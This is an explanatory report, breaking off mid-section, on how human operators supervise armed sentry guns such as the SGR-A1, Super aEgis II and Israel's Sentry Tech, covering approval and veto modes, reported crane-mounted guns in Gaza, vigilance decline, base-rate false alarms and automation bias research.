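# Human supervision of armed sentry systems: fatigue, automation bias and safeguards

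## What is an armed sentry system, and what does its operator do?

An armed sentry system is a weapon that guards a fixed place or line, such as an air base or a border fence. Its sensors and software find and follow targets while a person supervises. The best-known examples are machine-gun turrets that South Korean and Israeli companies developed in the 2000s to watch borders. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) found only three models in the world at the time. Armies then used these guns mainly for surveillance, with the automation keeping watch and a person doing the shooting.

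The operator is the person who can approve, refuse or stop the weapon's fire. The software in these guns could not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, so any judgement about whether to shoot had to come from the operator in a control room. The operator may be short of sleep, bored, or too ready to accept the label on the screen.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a figure on foot appears 1,500 metres in front of a gun on a winter night. The sequence in this invented example combines what SIPRI and others report about several different guns.

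1. Detection. An infrared camera picks up something warm that moves, and the software flags it. All three guns in the 2017 survey paired infrared cameras with ordinary digital ones. The operator has done nothing yet, and may have done nothing for hours.
2. Classification. The software sorts the warm shape into a category (person, animal, vehicle), chiefly from patterns of heat and motion. Some guns reportedly pick up a little more: the South Korean SGR-A1 could recognise arms held high in surrender, and the Super aEgis II, also South Korean, could sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. The operator looks at the picture and forms a separate opinion. Is it a person? Is the person armed, and what might they be doing out there?
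3. Tracking. The turret and cameras follow the figure without help. The operator watches for a change of direction or a dropped bundle, and finds out whether a friendly patrol is in the area.
4. Challenge. On the SGR-A1 and the Israeli gun, the operator speaks to the figure through audio equipment on the turret and gives a warning. The Super aEgis II has a speech interface that can question and warn people with no operator involved.
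5. Request to fire. The figure keeps coming. The machine holds its aim and signals that it has a target, and the operator reports to a commander. The SGR-A1 reportedly needed at least two people for each robot, one operator and one commander.
6. Decision. This belongs to the people: refuse, wait, warn again or approve.
7. Fire. In the most guarded setting of the Super aEgis II, the operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a separate manual command to shoot. The machine keeps the aim.
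8. Review. The machine has a recording. The operator and commander go over it to learn who the figure was and whether the label was right.

Sources disagree on which tasks fall to the operator and which to the machine, even for a single gun. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in a commercial weapons database, describes the SGR-A1 as issuing the challenge itself. In that description, the machine treats anyone who enters Korea's demilitarized zone as an enemy, then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code. An operator who has spoken to the person and heard an answer, or heard nothing, has evidence that did not come from the classifier. If the machine issues the challenge, the operator may only get another machine output to accept or reject.

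The classification step has probably changed most since 2017, when no deployed system could detect suspicious behaviour in people. Image recognition has improved a great deal, but classifying a person's appearance more accurately does not reveal their intent, which the operator must still judge.

### Approval mode and veto mode

In approval mode, which military writers usually call "human in the loop", the weapon fires only after the operator has approved the engagement. In veto mode, usually called "human on the loop", it fires by itself unless the operator stops it in time. In a third setting, "human out of the loop", nobody supervises in real time, so the operator has no job to do.

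The winter-night engagement can run identically in both modes up to the request to fire. In veto mode, the machine might then show a ten-second countdown.

| | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| For the gun to fire, the operator must | check the target and give the command | do nothing |
| For the gun to hold fire, the operator must | refuse, or do nothing | notice, judge and press stop within ten seconds |
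| If the operator has nodded off | the figure walks on towards the fence | the gun shoots the figure |
| If the figure is a farmer and the label reads "armed intruder" | the farmer is safe unless the operator agrees with the label | the farmer is safe only if the operator disagrees in time |

If the operator falls asleep for thirty seconds, an intruder can get through in approval mode, while in veto mode the system can kill a farmer. Approval mode is therefore much safer for people in front of the gun, provided the operator checks each request. An operator who approves every request without checking it delays firing slightly compared with veto mode but gives the target no more scrutiny.

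The time an operator has to decide depends on the target's distance and speed. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second needs about twelve minutes to cover a kilometre, so speed is seldom a reason to use veto mode against people on foot on open ground. Someone who breaks cover 100 metres from the fence and runs at five metres a second reaches it in twenty seconds. Other automated weapons leave the operator far less time. SIPRI gives six seconds from target detection to missile launch for Rapier, then the UK's main air defence system, and notes that the devices that protect tanks by shooting down incoming rockets act too fast for anyone to authorise or supervise the shot. One of these devices reacts in under a millisecond. Their operators can veto a shot only by switching the device off beforehand.

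### The South Korean guns

In September 2006, South Korea unveiled the SGR-A1, a sentry robot made by Samsung Techwin. The deputy commerce minister, Lee Jae-Hoon, said it combined surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition in "a single unit" (Farivar, 2006, *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve*). The government expected to buy 1,000 at $200,000 each for the northern border, the coasts and military airfields. The Commerce Ministry also claimed that the robot could tell people from vehicles, sound an alarm, and fire either a machine gun or rubber bullets (*Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*, The New York Sun).

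Dunnigan (2008), in *Humans 1, Technology 0*, reported that South Korea had halted plans to replace human guards along parts of the border after a year-long test, because the sensors failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. By July 2010 the army was trying again. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), citing the Yonhap news agency, describes a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the zone, this time with a machine gun and a 40 mm grenade launcher. The army had also deployed the gun experimentally in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to SIPRI, which listed it as retired by 2017.

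Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. Alexander Velez-Green of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced it in a Lawfare essay as a robot able to "autonomously identify and destroy targets". Samsung Techwin's spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, had denied in 2010 that it could fire automatically. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and so had little reason to play down their capabilities, wrote that the robot fires if a human grants the command. SIPRI likewise reports that it could only alert an operator, who then took over. Velez-Green himself concludes, in a passage reproduced in Stanford CIS's *The Foreign Policy Essay*, that the conflicting reports leave the question open. He argues that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to an autonomous function if there had been one, given the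 bad press South Korea had already received over "killer robots" at its border.

That last argument makes Samsung's denial less convincing, but it isn't evidence that the function existed. Even if the function did exist, that wouldn't mean it was used, and SIPRI's account of the three guns contains no case in which one fired without an operator's approval.

Nobody disputes that the Super aEgis II has an automatic mode, because its maker, DODAAM, designed the gun around it. StrategyPage (2011), a military-affairs website, describes a turret of about 200 kilograms with a 12.7 mm machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher, a day camera that can spot a man-sized target at 3,000 metres, and a heat-sensing camera that can do so at 2,200 metres. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the gun as autonomously detecting and firing at people up to 3 kilometres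 away. In the other accounts, 3 kilometres is the distance at which the camera can detect a person in daylight. That doesn't show that the gun can hit someone at that distance, let alone that the operator can see what the person is carrying.

The Super aEgis II was originally designed to carry out every step on its own. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then revised the gun to offer approval, veto and unsupervised settings. The password is part of the approval setting, which DODAAM said all its users at the time had chosen.

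This account is less reassuring than it sounds. The statement about how customers use the gun comes from the company that sells it, and the safeguard is only a setting, because the unsupervised mode remained in the product. SIPRI does not say who can change the setting or whether the change needs permission. The most one can conclude is that customers who had the choice reportedly kept a person in charge of the trigger.

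Reports also differ over where the gun has been placed. IEEE Spectrum mentions reported tests in the demilitarized zone (DMZ), while StrategyPage places the turrets across the zone from North Korea, under operators who control whether they can fire. SIPRI says that neither Korean gun was ever deployed inside the zone, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, and that the Super aEgis II is at air bases and other important sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Some of the disagreement may come from loose wording, since journalists often write "the DMZ" for the whole guarded strip alongside it.

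### The Israeli towers and the cranes in Gaza

Israel's system has the longest record of use. The manufacturer, Rafael, calls it Sentry Tech, and the army calls it Roeh-Yoreh ("See-Shoot"). StrategyPage (2010) describes unmanned armoured towers along the 51-kilometre Gaza border, each about five metres tall and two metres across, with a remotely controlled machine gun concealed in a shelter at the top. The machine only alerts an operator that somebody is in the zone. The operator then takes control, speaks, and decides whether to shoot. This is a strong form of approval mode, because the operator does more than consent to the machine's proposal.

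Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says* dates the towers' introduction to 2008 and says the army had used them only in Gaza before a 2024 plan to deploy them in the West Bank. Israeli Army Radio reported that dozens of towers would be placed at settlement entrances and other control points there, under the 636 Reconnaissance Unit, despite the towers' failure against Hamas drones on 7 October 2023. Manufacture had already begun. Middle East Eye calls the weapons both "automated" and "remotely controlled", but only "remotely controlled" describes how they fire.

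Moving the towers from the Gaza fence to a settlement entrance would change the operator's work even if the towers stayed the same. Along the fence, the army used them against Palestinians who approached the barrier, where any approach was suspect. At a settlement entrance, people come and go all day. The base rate, the share of real threats among everything the sensors pick up, would probably be much lower, and the operator would learn almost nothing from an alert that somebody is present.

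Reports of guns on cranes in Gaza began to appear in June 2026. *Israeli surveillance cranes mounted with machineguns add to psychological pressure in Gaza* (The National, 2026) cites a figure of 23 cranes with machine guns and advanced surveillance equipment from Gaza's Government Media Office, part of the Hamas-run administration. The office says the cranes are east of the "yellow line" that divides Israeli-controlled areas from the places where most civilians live. UNICEF's *Geneva Palais Briefing* (UNICEF Canada, 19 June 2026) reports that a round from a crane-mounted gun hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent.

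The evidence for particular shootings varies. The National reports that a bullet killed Khalil Al Masri, 42, on 13 June at a coffee shop in Gaza City, far from the cranes. Local investigators told his family that no drone had been overhead and that they had found no nearby source of gunfire, so they inferred by elimination that the shot most likely came from a crane. The Israeli army had not commented. The closest thing to an Israeli explanation in the article comes from Kobi Michael, a researcher at two Israeli institutes who does not speak for the army. He said that demolished houses block the view at ground level, so the army needs height to see whether Hamas is rearming, but this does not explain why the cranes carry guns as well as cameras.

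In *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, an article for Novara Media, Carroll (2026) describes the guns as remotely operated, citing human rights groups and journalists in Gaza. One of those journalists says that they fire "randomly and almost continuously". If they are remotely operated, a person fires each shot and need not be approving or vetoing a machine's choice. But UNICEF's account does not describe how the gun worked, and neither Carroll nor The National explains what the software does, how many guns one operator handles or who authorises fire. The crane-mounted guns are fixed and have surveillance equipment, but it is still unclear whether they have the automated detection and tracking of an armed sentry system. These reports do not establish that any of them fired without a human command.

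### Why so much of the evidence comes from air defence

Sentry guns are few and their owners publish little about them, whereas automated air defences are old, common and much better documented. The three most relevant here are Patriot, a US land-based missile system; Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system; and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship against missiles in the last seconds of their flight. Phalanx is the clearest example of point defence because it covers only the small zone around its ship or base. Patriot guards a wider area. Aegis moves with its ship and can attack as well as defend, so it is comparable to a sentry gun only when its crew stays with what it is protecting and waits for something to approach.

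*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also says that weapons that apply force based on sensor inputs have existed for years. It describes them as mostly defensive, and often fixed in place and close to their operator.

The crew's work follows the same sequence as at a fence. A radar detects an object, the software classifies it, and a person approves the fire or stands ready to stop it. Phalanx's control system checks how fast an object is moving, whether it is getting closer, and whether its predicted path leads to the defended point. It engages only within speed limits that the crew can adjust. SIPRI assumes, without firm information, that last-ditch guns such as Phalanx normally run in veto mode. Patriot's mode depends on the threat and the circumstances. Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence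 against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Air defence systems have a larger accident record than sentry guns, partly because they are more common and have existed for longer. The 2017 survey counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences and four with any connection to sentry guns, and the first automatic air defence system dates from the Second World War. Air defence accidents are also better documented. When a crew shoots down an airliner or an allied jet, as the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, governments hold inquiries and some of the findings become public, while a wrongful shooting at a border seldom leaves a comparable record.

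Lessons from air defence apply only partly to sentry guns, for two reasons. Air defence crews work in seconds or a few minutes, while an operator watching a fence may have ten minutes with a walking figure, so lessons about haste will often overstate the pressure at a sentry post. Identification, however, is harder at a sentry post. A missile can be recognised by its speed and path, and a friendly aircraft can answer an electronic query, but a person in a field has no transponder and no distinctive speed. The land-based Centurion gun can engage only incoming projectiles, while Phalanx, a similar gun used at sea, can also fire on fast boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the higher risk on land of collateral damage and of hitting the wrong target. That higher risk also applies to sentry guns, which are aimed at people on land.

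### Terms for what goes wrong with the operator

Researchers have separate words for the ways in which a supervisor's check can fail. The examples that follow are all invented.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, an operator might read "armed person" on the screen and never zoom in to look for the weapon. This bias leads to two types of error. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice, such as by approving a shot at someone whose "weapon" is a shepherd's stick. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The operator might overlook a person crawling along a ditch, faintly visible on the video the whole way, because the software has drawn no box around them. The South Korean sensors that reportedly missed people crossing the border would have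 created many opportunities for omission errors.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known failures warrant. Suppose an operator knows from the log that the infrared camera misidentifies animals as people on foggy nights. The operator is complacent if they stop comparing the two cameras in fog because the past month went well, even if nothing goes wrong for years.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice from a machine. For example, after forty alerts caused by wild boar, an operator might dismiss the forty-first, even though it was caused by a man with a rifle. Trying to reduce automation bias simply by making operators distrust the machine may make this error more common.

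Return to manual control means taking over a task by hand after the automation that did it has failed or been switched off. For example, if the tracker freezes, the operator may have to steer the camera with a joystick for the first time in months. The fallback is what the weapon and crew do when the machine, the data link or the operator fails. For example, the gun might lock itself while a patrol drives out to the fence.

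Reducing the effects of fatigue was part of the sales case for these guns. Samsung Techwin's spokesman told Stars and Stripes, in remarks quoted by the military website We Are The Mighty, that human soldiers "can easily fall asleep" and that their concentration fades over time, whereas the robot's surveillance is automatic. That is a reasonable claim about the cameras, but the SGR-A1 still needed its operator and commander, who can also fall asleep.

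An operator can be tired in two ways. The first is sleep loss, which is fatigue from long wakefulness or from short, broken or badly timed sleep. An operator on a fifth consecutive night shift, after four hours of daytime sleep in a noisy barracks, has it before the watch begins. The second is passive fatigue, which comes from a long, monotonous task that requires little action and can affect even a person who slept well. Three hours into a quiet watch on an empty fence, a rested operator may be staring at the screen and taking in very little. An operator can have both kinds of fatigue at once, and a livelier task does not make up for lost sleep.

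In either case, the measurable sign is often the vigilance decrement, in which operators detect fewer targets, or detect them more slowly, as the watch goes on. For example, if a supervisor sends a test figure towards the fence in the first ten minutes, the operator might report it at once. Two hours later, the operator might report the same figure late or miss it.

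## Why is it hard to keep watching for a rare intruder?

The vigilance decrement became a military problem in the Second World War. British airmen on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines, and they missed more blips as the patrol went on, despite long training and every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

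### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth turned the radar watch into a laboratory task. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of the research for those who guard US nuclear sites, describes the set-up. For two hours, watchers faced a blank clock face while a black pointer moved 0.3 inches along the edge once a second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the watcher had to press a key. The double jump was easy to see for anyone who knew it was coming.

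*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on military crews, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Similar declines have since been found in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. If sentry operators follow the same pattern, most of the decline caused by the task alone will occur in the first hour of a six-hour watch.

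Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to Klein and Feltmate's history of the field, *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Urging the watchers to be especially attentive had no effect, so a commander's reminders alone probably won't keep a night shift alert.

US Army researchers later ran a version with soldiers and rifles. In *Effects of Intermittent Stimuli on Marksmanship and Vigilance During Simulated Sentry Duty*, McBride, Johnson and colleagues (2001) put eleven soldiers in a mock foxhole for six three-hour sessions. Silhouettes popped up at a simulated 300 metres. The soldiers tapped a key when they saw one and fired if it was an enemy; a small red light marked the friendly ones. Detection slowed after the first half hour and kept slowing. But the soldiers still detected 94 to 96 percent of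 the targets, and neither their friend-or-foe decisions nor their marksmanship got worse.

Those detections took about a second and a half on average. Even twice that would hardly matter against someone who needs twelve minutes to walk a kilometre. But the conditions were favourable. The soldiers worked in the morning after an early night, and a target appeared every two and a half minutes on average. Real sentries may stand six-hour watches for weeks without a significant event, according to See.

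How long the target stays in view also matters. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal remains visible until someone notices it. A figure crossing open ground is close to that case, but one who slips between two bushes in a couple of seconds is much more like the double jump of Mackworth's pointer.

### What gets worse during a watch

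A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from everything else (a loss of sensitivity), may be demanding more evidence before reporting anything, or may have stopped looking.

Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for this problem, measures a watcher's sensitivity by comparing hits with false alarms. The measure is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. Suppose a watcher starts with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms, giving a d′ of about 2. An hour later, the rates are 69 and 7 percent. The watcher is missing about twice as many signals, but d′ is still about 2 because only the threshold for reporting has risen. If hits had fallen to 69 percent while false alarms stayed at 16 percent, d′ would have dropped to about 1.5.

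When an armed sentry system is in approval mode, an operator with a stricter threshold lets more intruders through but is also less likely to agree when the system mistakes a farmer for one. An operator who has lost sensitivity makes both mistakes more often, so farmers are at greater risk too.

Until the 1980s most researchers put the decline down mainly to a stricter threshold. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues changed that view. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of the 138 conditions it covered, drawn from 42 studies, with an average effect size of 0.73. On harder tasks, watchers started with lower sensitivity and lost more of it. A fast stream of events made the loss much worse when watchers had to compare a physical change, such as a change in brightness, with a remembered standard, but it made little difference in some other tasks.

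Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks produce almost no false alarms. A rate near zero has no room to fall, so when watchers adopt a stricter threshold, the formula wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. The objection has merit, although Klein and Feltmate think it went too far in dismissing the loss. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method that better separates the possibilities and found that watchers lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter threshold and had more lapses. When other researchers applied that method to a different, large set of results, they found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

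### Depletion, boredom or a bad display

The leading explanation comes from the psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues, who argued that watching is hard work. They proposed that attention uses limited mental resources, which can't recover during an unbroken watch, so performance drops as they run down. The meta-analysis fits this account, since performance declined more steeply on harder tasks. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reports further support from experiments where accuracy fell more when the task used both spatial and verbal memory than when it used only one. Lost sleep seems to increase the effect of difficulty, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

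Others think the task is too empty. In older versions of this view, monotony lowers arousal; in newer ones, the watcher starts responding on autopilot or the mind wanders. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that low arousal alone cannot explain why people find watching tiring and stressful. In one three-hour experiment, both a quiet monitoring task and a hectic one with buttons, levers and pedals raised stress hormones. Mind-wandering fits this evidence better, perhaps because dragging one's attention back to a dull screen takes effort.

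Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, argued in 2013 that attention declines in experiments because typical laboratory displays bore people and take away their sense of control. He argued that real workplaces need not do either. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, which concerns drivers supervising automated cars, lists poor display usability among the proposed causes of fatigue, along with too little stimulation, rare critical events and high workload. If Hancock is right, a better console could prevent much of the decline in attention without shortening anyone's watch.

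Depletion and the struggle against boredom both feel like effort, so asking people how hard they worked cannot show which is responsible. A better experiment would vary difficulty and dullness separately. If depletion is the cause, fainter targets should steepen the decline even on an interesting screen. If boredom is the cause, a busier scene should flatten the decline even though it makes the work harder. If Hancock is right, giving the watcher more control should be enough to flatten it, even with targets just as faint and rare. The experimenters would also need to track the watchers' eyes to catch lapses, and to use a task that produces enough false alarms to measure.

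The results so far are mixed. Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and the decline began from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for hours and found little or no decline, though the watchers missed many signals throughout. Jenkins (1958) interrupted his watchers for 30 seconds every five minutes, which greatly reduced the decline. This is hard to reconcile with the depletion account, because 30 seconds is a short time to restore depleted resources.

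One compromise, resource-control theory, holds that the watcher's attentional resources don't run down, but the watcher gradually loses control over them, so more go to daydreams. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and control decline together, as this theory predicts. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will be enough. Warm himself wrote in 1977 that the theories were not mutually exclusive.

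### Two drone experiments

Two simulations by Warm and others come closer to a sentry's job than the clock does. Gunn and colleagues (2005) had people watch for threat warnings during a simulated drone mission while also searching for targets. Participants detected fewer of the warnings as the task went on, though it lasted only about 32 minutes. Parsons and colleagues (2007) then let participants use the mouse to destroy any threat to the drone they detected, and the decline disappeared.

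This seems to support Hancock's view, since the participants had gained some control. But *Target Acquisition with UAVS*, an earlier conference paper by Gunn, Nelson and colleagues (2002), describes a version in which spotting a threat already led to a manual job, finding the target. So having something to do next may not be enough to prevent a decline. It may matter that the action ends the threat, or some other difference between the experiments may explain the result. Regular decisions don't always prevent a decline either. In a two-hour simulation with four drones, people had plenty of decisions to make and still became less accurate on the harder of two surveillance tasks.

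A sentry operator can rarely act as Parsons's participants did, because there is rarely anything to act on. It is also dangerous to rely on the chance to shoot to keep operators attentive, because it gives them a reason to want the next figure to be a target, and most figures at a fence are harmless.

### One real intruder in a hundred alerts

The share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, which is how often armed intruders appear among the movements detected. A hypothetical sentry system classifies 1,000 movements a night. One movement in 10,000 is an armed intruder, so one appears about every ten nights. The software catches 99 percent of armed intruders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. These would be very good figures for a machine that has to distinguish between people, deer and blowing plastic in the dark.

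Over ten nights:

- 10,000 movements include 1 armed intruder and 9,999 harmless movements.
- The software flags 0.99 of an intruder on average (1 × 0.99).
- It also flags about 100 harmless movements (9,999 × 0.01).
- The operator therefore gets about 101 alerts, or 10 a night, and roughly one of them is real.

This machine is 99 percent accurate, yet 99 percent of its alerts are false. Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had the same kind of problem, with friendly aircraft instead of deer.

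Now suppose the operator opens an alert and sees a figure carrying something long and thin. Say that 80 percent of armed intruders look like that, and so do 4 percent of the harmless movements that the software flags. The picture is then 20 times likelier if the figure is an armed intruder. What the operator should conclude depends on the odds before looking:

*odds after looking = odds before looking × 20*

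A new operator may come from a training course where half the alerts were real, so the operator starts with odds of 1 to 1 that an alert is real. Seeing the picture raises the odds to 20 to 1, which makes the operator 95 percent sure that the figure is an armed intruder. After months at the post, the same operator has learned that the starting odds are about 1 to 101. The same picture now raises them only to 20 to 101, a chance of about 17 percent, so the operator is right to doubt the alert.

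In experiments, people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. When such rows were rare, people correctly reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and argued that much of the ordinary vigilance decrement occurs because people start a session expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. The people in these studies were looking at raw events, not a machine's alerts, but an operator has the same reason to adjust.

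How much evidence the operator should demand also depends on what happens next. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to act when the evidence favours an intruder by more than

*(false alerts ÷ real alerts) × (cost of acting wrongly ÷ cost of wrongly doing nothing).*

If a false alarm and a missed intruder were equally bad, the picture would have to be 101 times likelier to come from an armed intruder than from a harmless movement before the operator should act on it. But zooming in on a deer takes only a few seconds, while ignoring an armed intruder could lead to deaths, so every alert deserves a closer look, even with almost no evidence of a threat. Firing should require much stronger evidence, because killing a farmer is irreversible and there is usually time to challenge the figure or send a patrol.

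### Crying wolf

In practice, operators who doubt the alerts tend to check them less carefully. This is the cry-wolf effect: after a run of false alarms, people respond to a true one late, half-heartedly or not at all. The incentives at the invented post encourage this. An operator who dismissed every alert unopened would be right 99 times in 100, but would miss every intruder the software detected. Experience may take a long time to correct the habit, since more than a third of operators would see no real alert in their first hundred.

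See's review lists two incidents that illustrate the problem. At Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010, nursing staff "tuned out" alarms for 20 minutes while a patient's heart slowed and stopped. The review attributes the death to "alarm fatigue". In 2012, three protesters broke into a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that stored enriched uranium. They set off alarms in the central system that the guards watched, but more than two hours passed before anyone detected the breach. The hospital case is clearer evidence of alarm fatigue, because the Oak Ridge record would look much the same if the guards' attention had simply lapsed. Neither incident shows how many false alarms it takes before operators stop looking.

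The obvious remedy is to cut false alerts. The table shows the effect at the invented post if the software still catches 99 percent of intruders but wrongly flags fewer harmless movements.

| Harmless movements wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Chance of an armed intruder after seeing the long, thin object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10 a night | 1 in 102 | 17% |
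| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 a night | 1 in 11 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 every five nights | 1 in 2 | 95% |

The improvement is real. In the bottom row an operator has every reason to take an alert seriously, and the base rate no longer swamps good evidence from the camera. (The table is generous to the engineers, since making software more reluctant to raise an alert usually means that it misses more intruders too.)

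But the operator in the bottom row gets no alerts on about four nights in five. Real intruders are no rarer than before, but nearly all the false alerts have gone. When an alert does sound, it comes after days without one, and the operator has had little recent practice in checking them. The National Academies' review reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when signals are infrequent and hard to predict. False alerts are a poor substitute for real signals, but they made the operator look at the screen and decide something. Unless someone inserts test targets, a better classifier leaves the operator with the kind of watch that Mackworth studied, but with far fewer events.

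The software also misses one armed intruder in a hundred, which at this post means one unflagged intruder in about 1,000 nights. It is hard to imagine anyone watching the raw video closely for nearly three years to catch one intruder.

### Night shifts and the body clock

The best evidence from people doing their real job comes from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Pigeau and colleagues (1995) inserted simulated aircraft tracks, which looked exactly like real ones, into the live picture that operators used to identify aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Across all shifts combined, performance did not decline with time on watch, but it did decline on the midnight shift (midnight to 7 a.m.).

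This gives some support to doubts that the decline in vigilance seen in the laboratory carries over to real work, but only in the daytime. It gives no reassurance about the night, when a border post most needs its operator.

Other professionals have not done as well by day. See describes a study in which 42 working CCTV operators watched 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23 percent lost concentration in the first half hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. They drifted in and out, which looks more like taking unofficial breaks than steadily losing the ability to concentrate. In another study, 30 ships' officers spent eight days in a realistic bridge simulator, with four hours on watch and eight off. They reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of every watch than at its start, whatever the time of day. But the researchers measured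 this with a separate attention test, whereas NORAD's operators were doing the job itself, so an officer who reacted slowly on the test would not necessarily have missed a ship.

We cannot tell from NORAD's midnight shift how much of the decline came from the hour and how much from lost sleep, since people who work at four in the morning have often slept badly the day before. The National Academies' review reports that lost sleep does the most harm in the early morning, so the two add to each other. The hour also seems to matter on its own. In Taub and Berger (1973), people who slept their usual eight hours, but several hours earlier or later than normal, became worse at detecting signals. An operator who sleeps soundly until the afternoon after a night watch may still be less sharp the next night than a colleague on days.

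## When do operators accept a wrong answer from the machine?

An operator whose alerts are nearly all false learns to doubt them, but can still put too much trust in the machine's other answer, silence. At the invented post, the software stays silent about nearly every movement and is almost always right, so the operator can come to rely on that silence completely.

### The first experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka drew attention to automation bias in the 1990s, when aircraft makers were filling cockpits with computers that monitored the flight and recommended actions. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the idea on students in a simplified flight simulator. The students had to steer while watching a set of gauges and responding to certain events. One group had only the gauges, which were always right. The other also had a computer that announced events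 and recommended responses. The computer was very reliable, but at a few points it missed an event or recommended the wrong response.

When the computer missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

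The first result matters most for a sentry post. Both groups had the same gauges, so adding a helpful machine made people worse at noticing what it missed. The participants were students with nothing at stake, but experienced people make similar mistakes. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots with a computer aid made better decisions when it was right but did worse than pilots without one when it was wrong, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

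The aid's errors did more harm when it recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. Rovira and colleagues found much the same with command-and-control decisions. On a sentry console, "armed person, 400 metres" may therefore be a safer message than "engage", even if the same classifier produces both.

### How checking fades

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in one model, based on attention. An operator who cannot watch everything takes attention away from whatever seems to need it least. At a sentry post, that might happen as follows:

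1. The machine is reliable. For weeks, every time the operator compares the label "animal" with the infrared picture, it is an animal.
2. Other tasks compete for attention. The radio needs answering, the log needs filling in, and a second gun has its own cameras.
3. The operator checks less, perhaps opening one camera instead of two.
4. Nothing bad happens, because the label was right anyway, and the operator finishes sooner.
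5. The operator learns that the skipped check was unnecessary and skips more of them.

A machine error can break this cycle only if the operator finds out about it, which is far from certain at a border. If the system labels a person "animal" and that person crosses and disappears, the operator's record shows no incident that night.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people overlooked failures in an automated monitoring system when they had other tasks to do at the same time, but seldom when monitoring was their only job. An operator who watches one gun on a quiet fence may therefore be less prone to this kind of complacency than one who supervises four guns and a radio, although the mind of an operator with little to do can also wander.

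Manzey and colleagues tested parts of the model on engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, a computer aid diagnosed the fault. The students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, which stayed visible for ten seconds each. They had hours of training, and the experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses.

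The students did check less over time, but they skipped only readings that were useful but not essential, and still opened about 93 percent of the essential ones. They were least thorough when verification took the most work. They completed nearly 98 percent of the steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for faults that also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. The equivalent at a fence would be an operator who still glances at the second camera but no longer challenges the figure over the loudspeaker.

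A second experiment gave the cycle less support. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference could easily be chance, but if over-reliance grows with every success, more students should have accepted the wrong diagnosis after twenty. Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits take months or years to form in real jobs, while their experiments lasted hours. So there is good evidence that people check less when checking is laborious or other work intervenes, but much weaker evidence that each success makes the next check more careless.

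### Looking without seeing

Some operators accept a wrong label because they never looked at the evidence against it, and others because they looked but decided that the machine must know better. In the spacecraft experiments, many people did neither.

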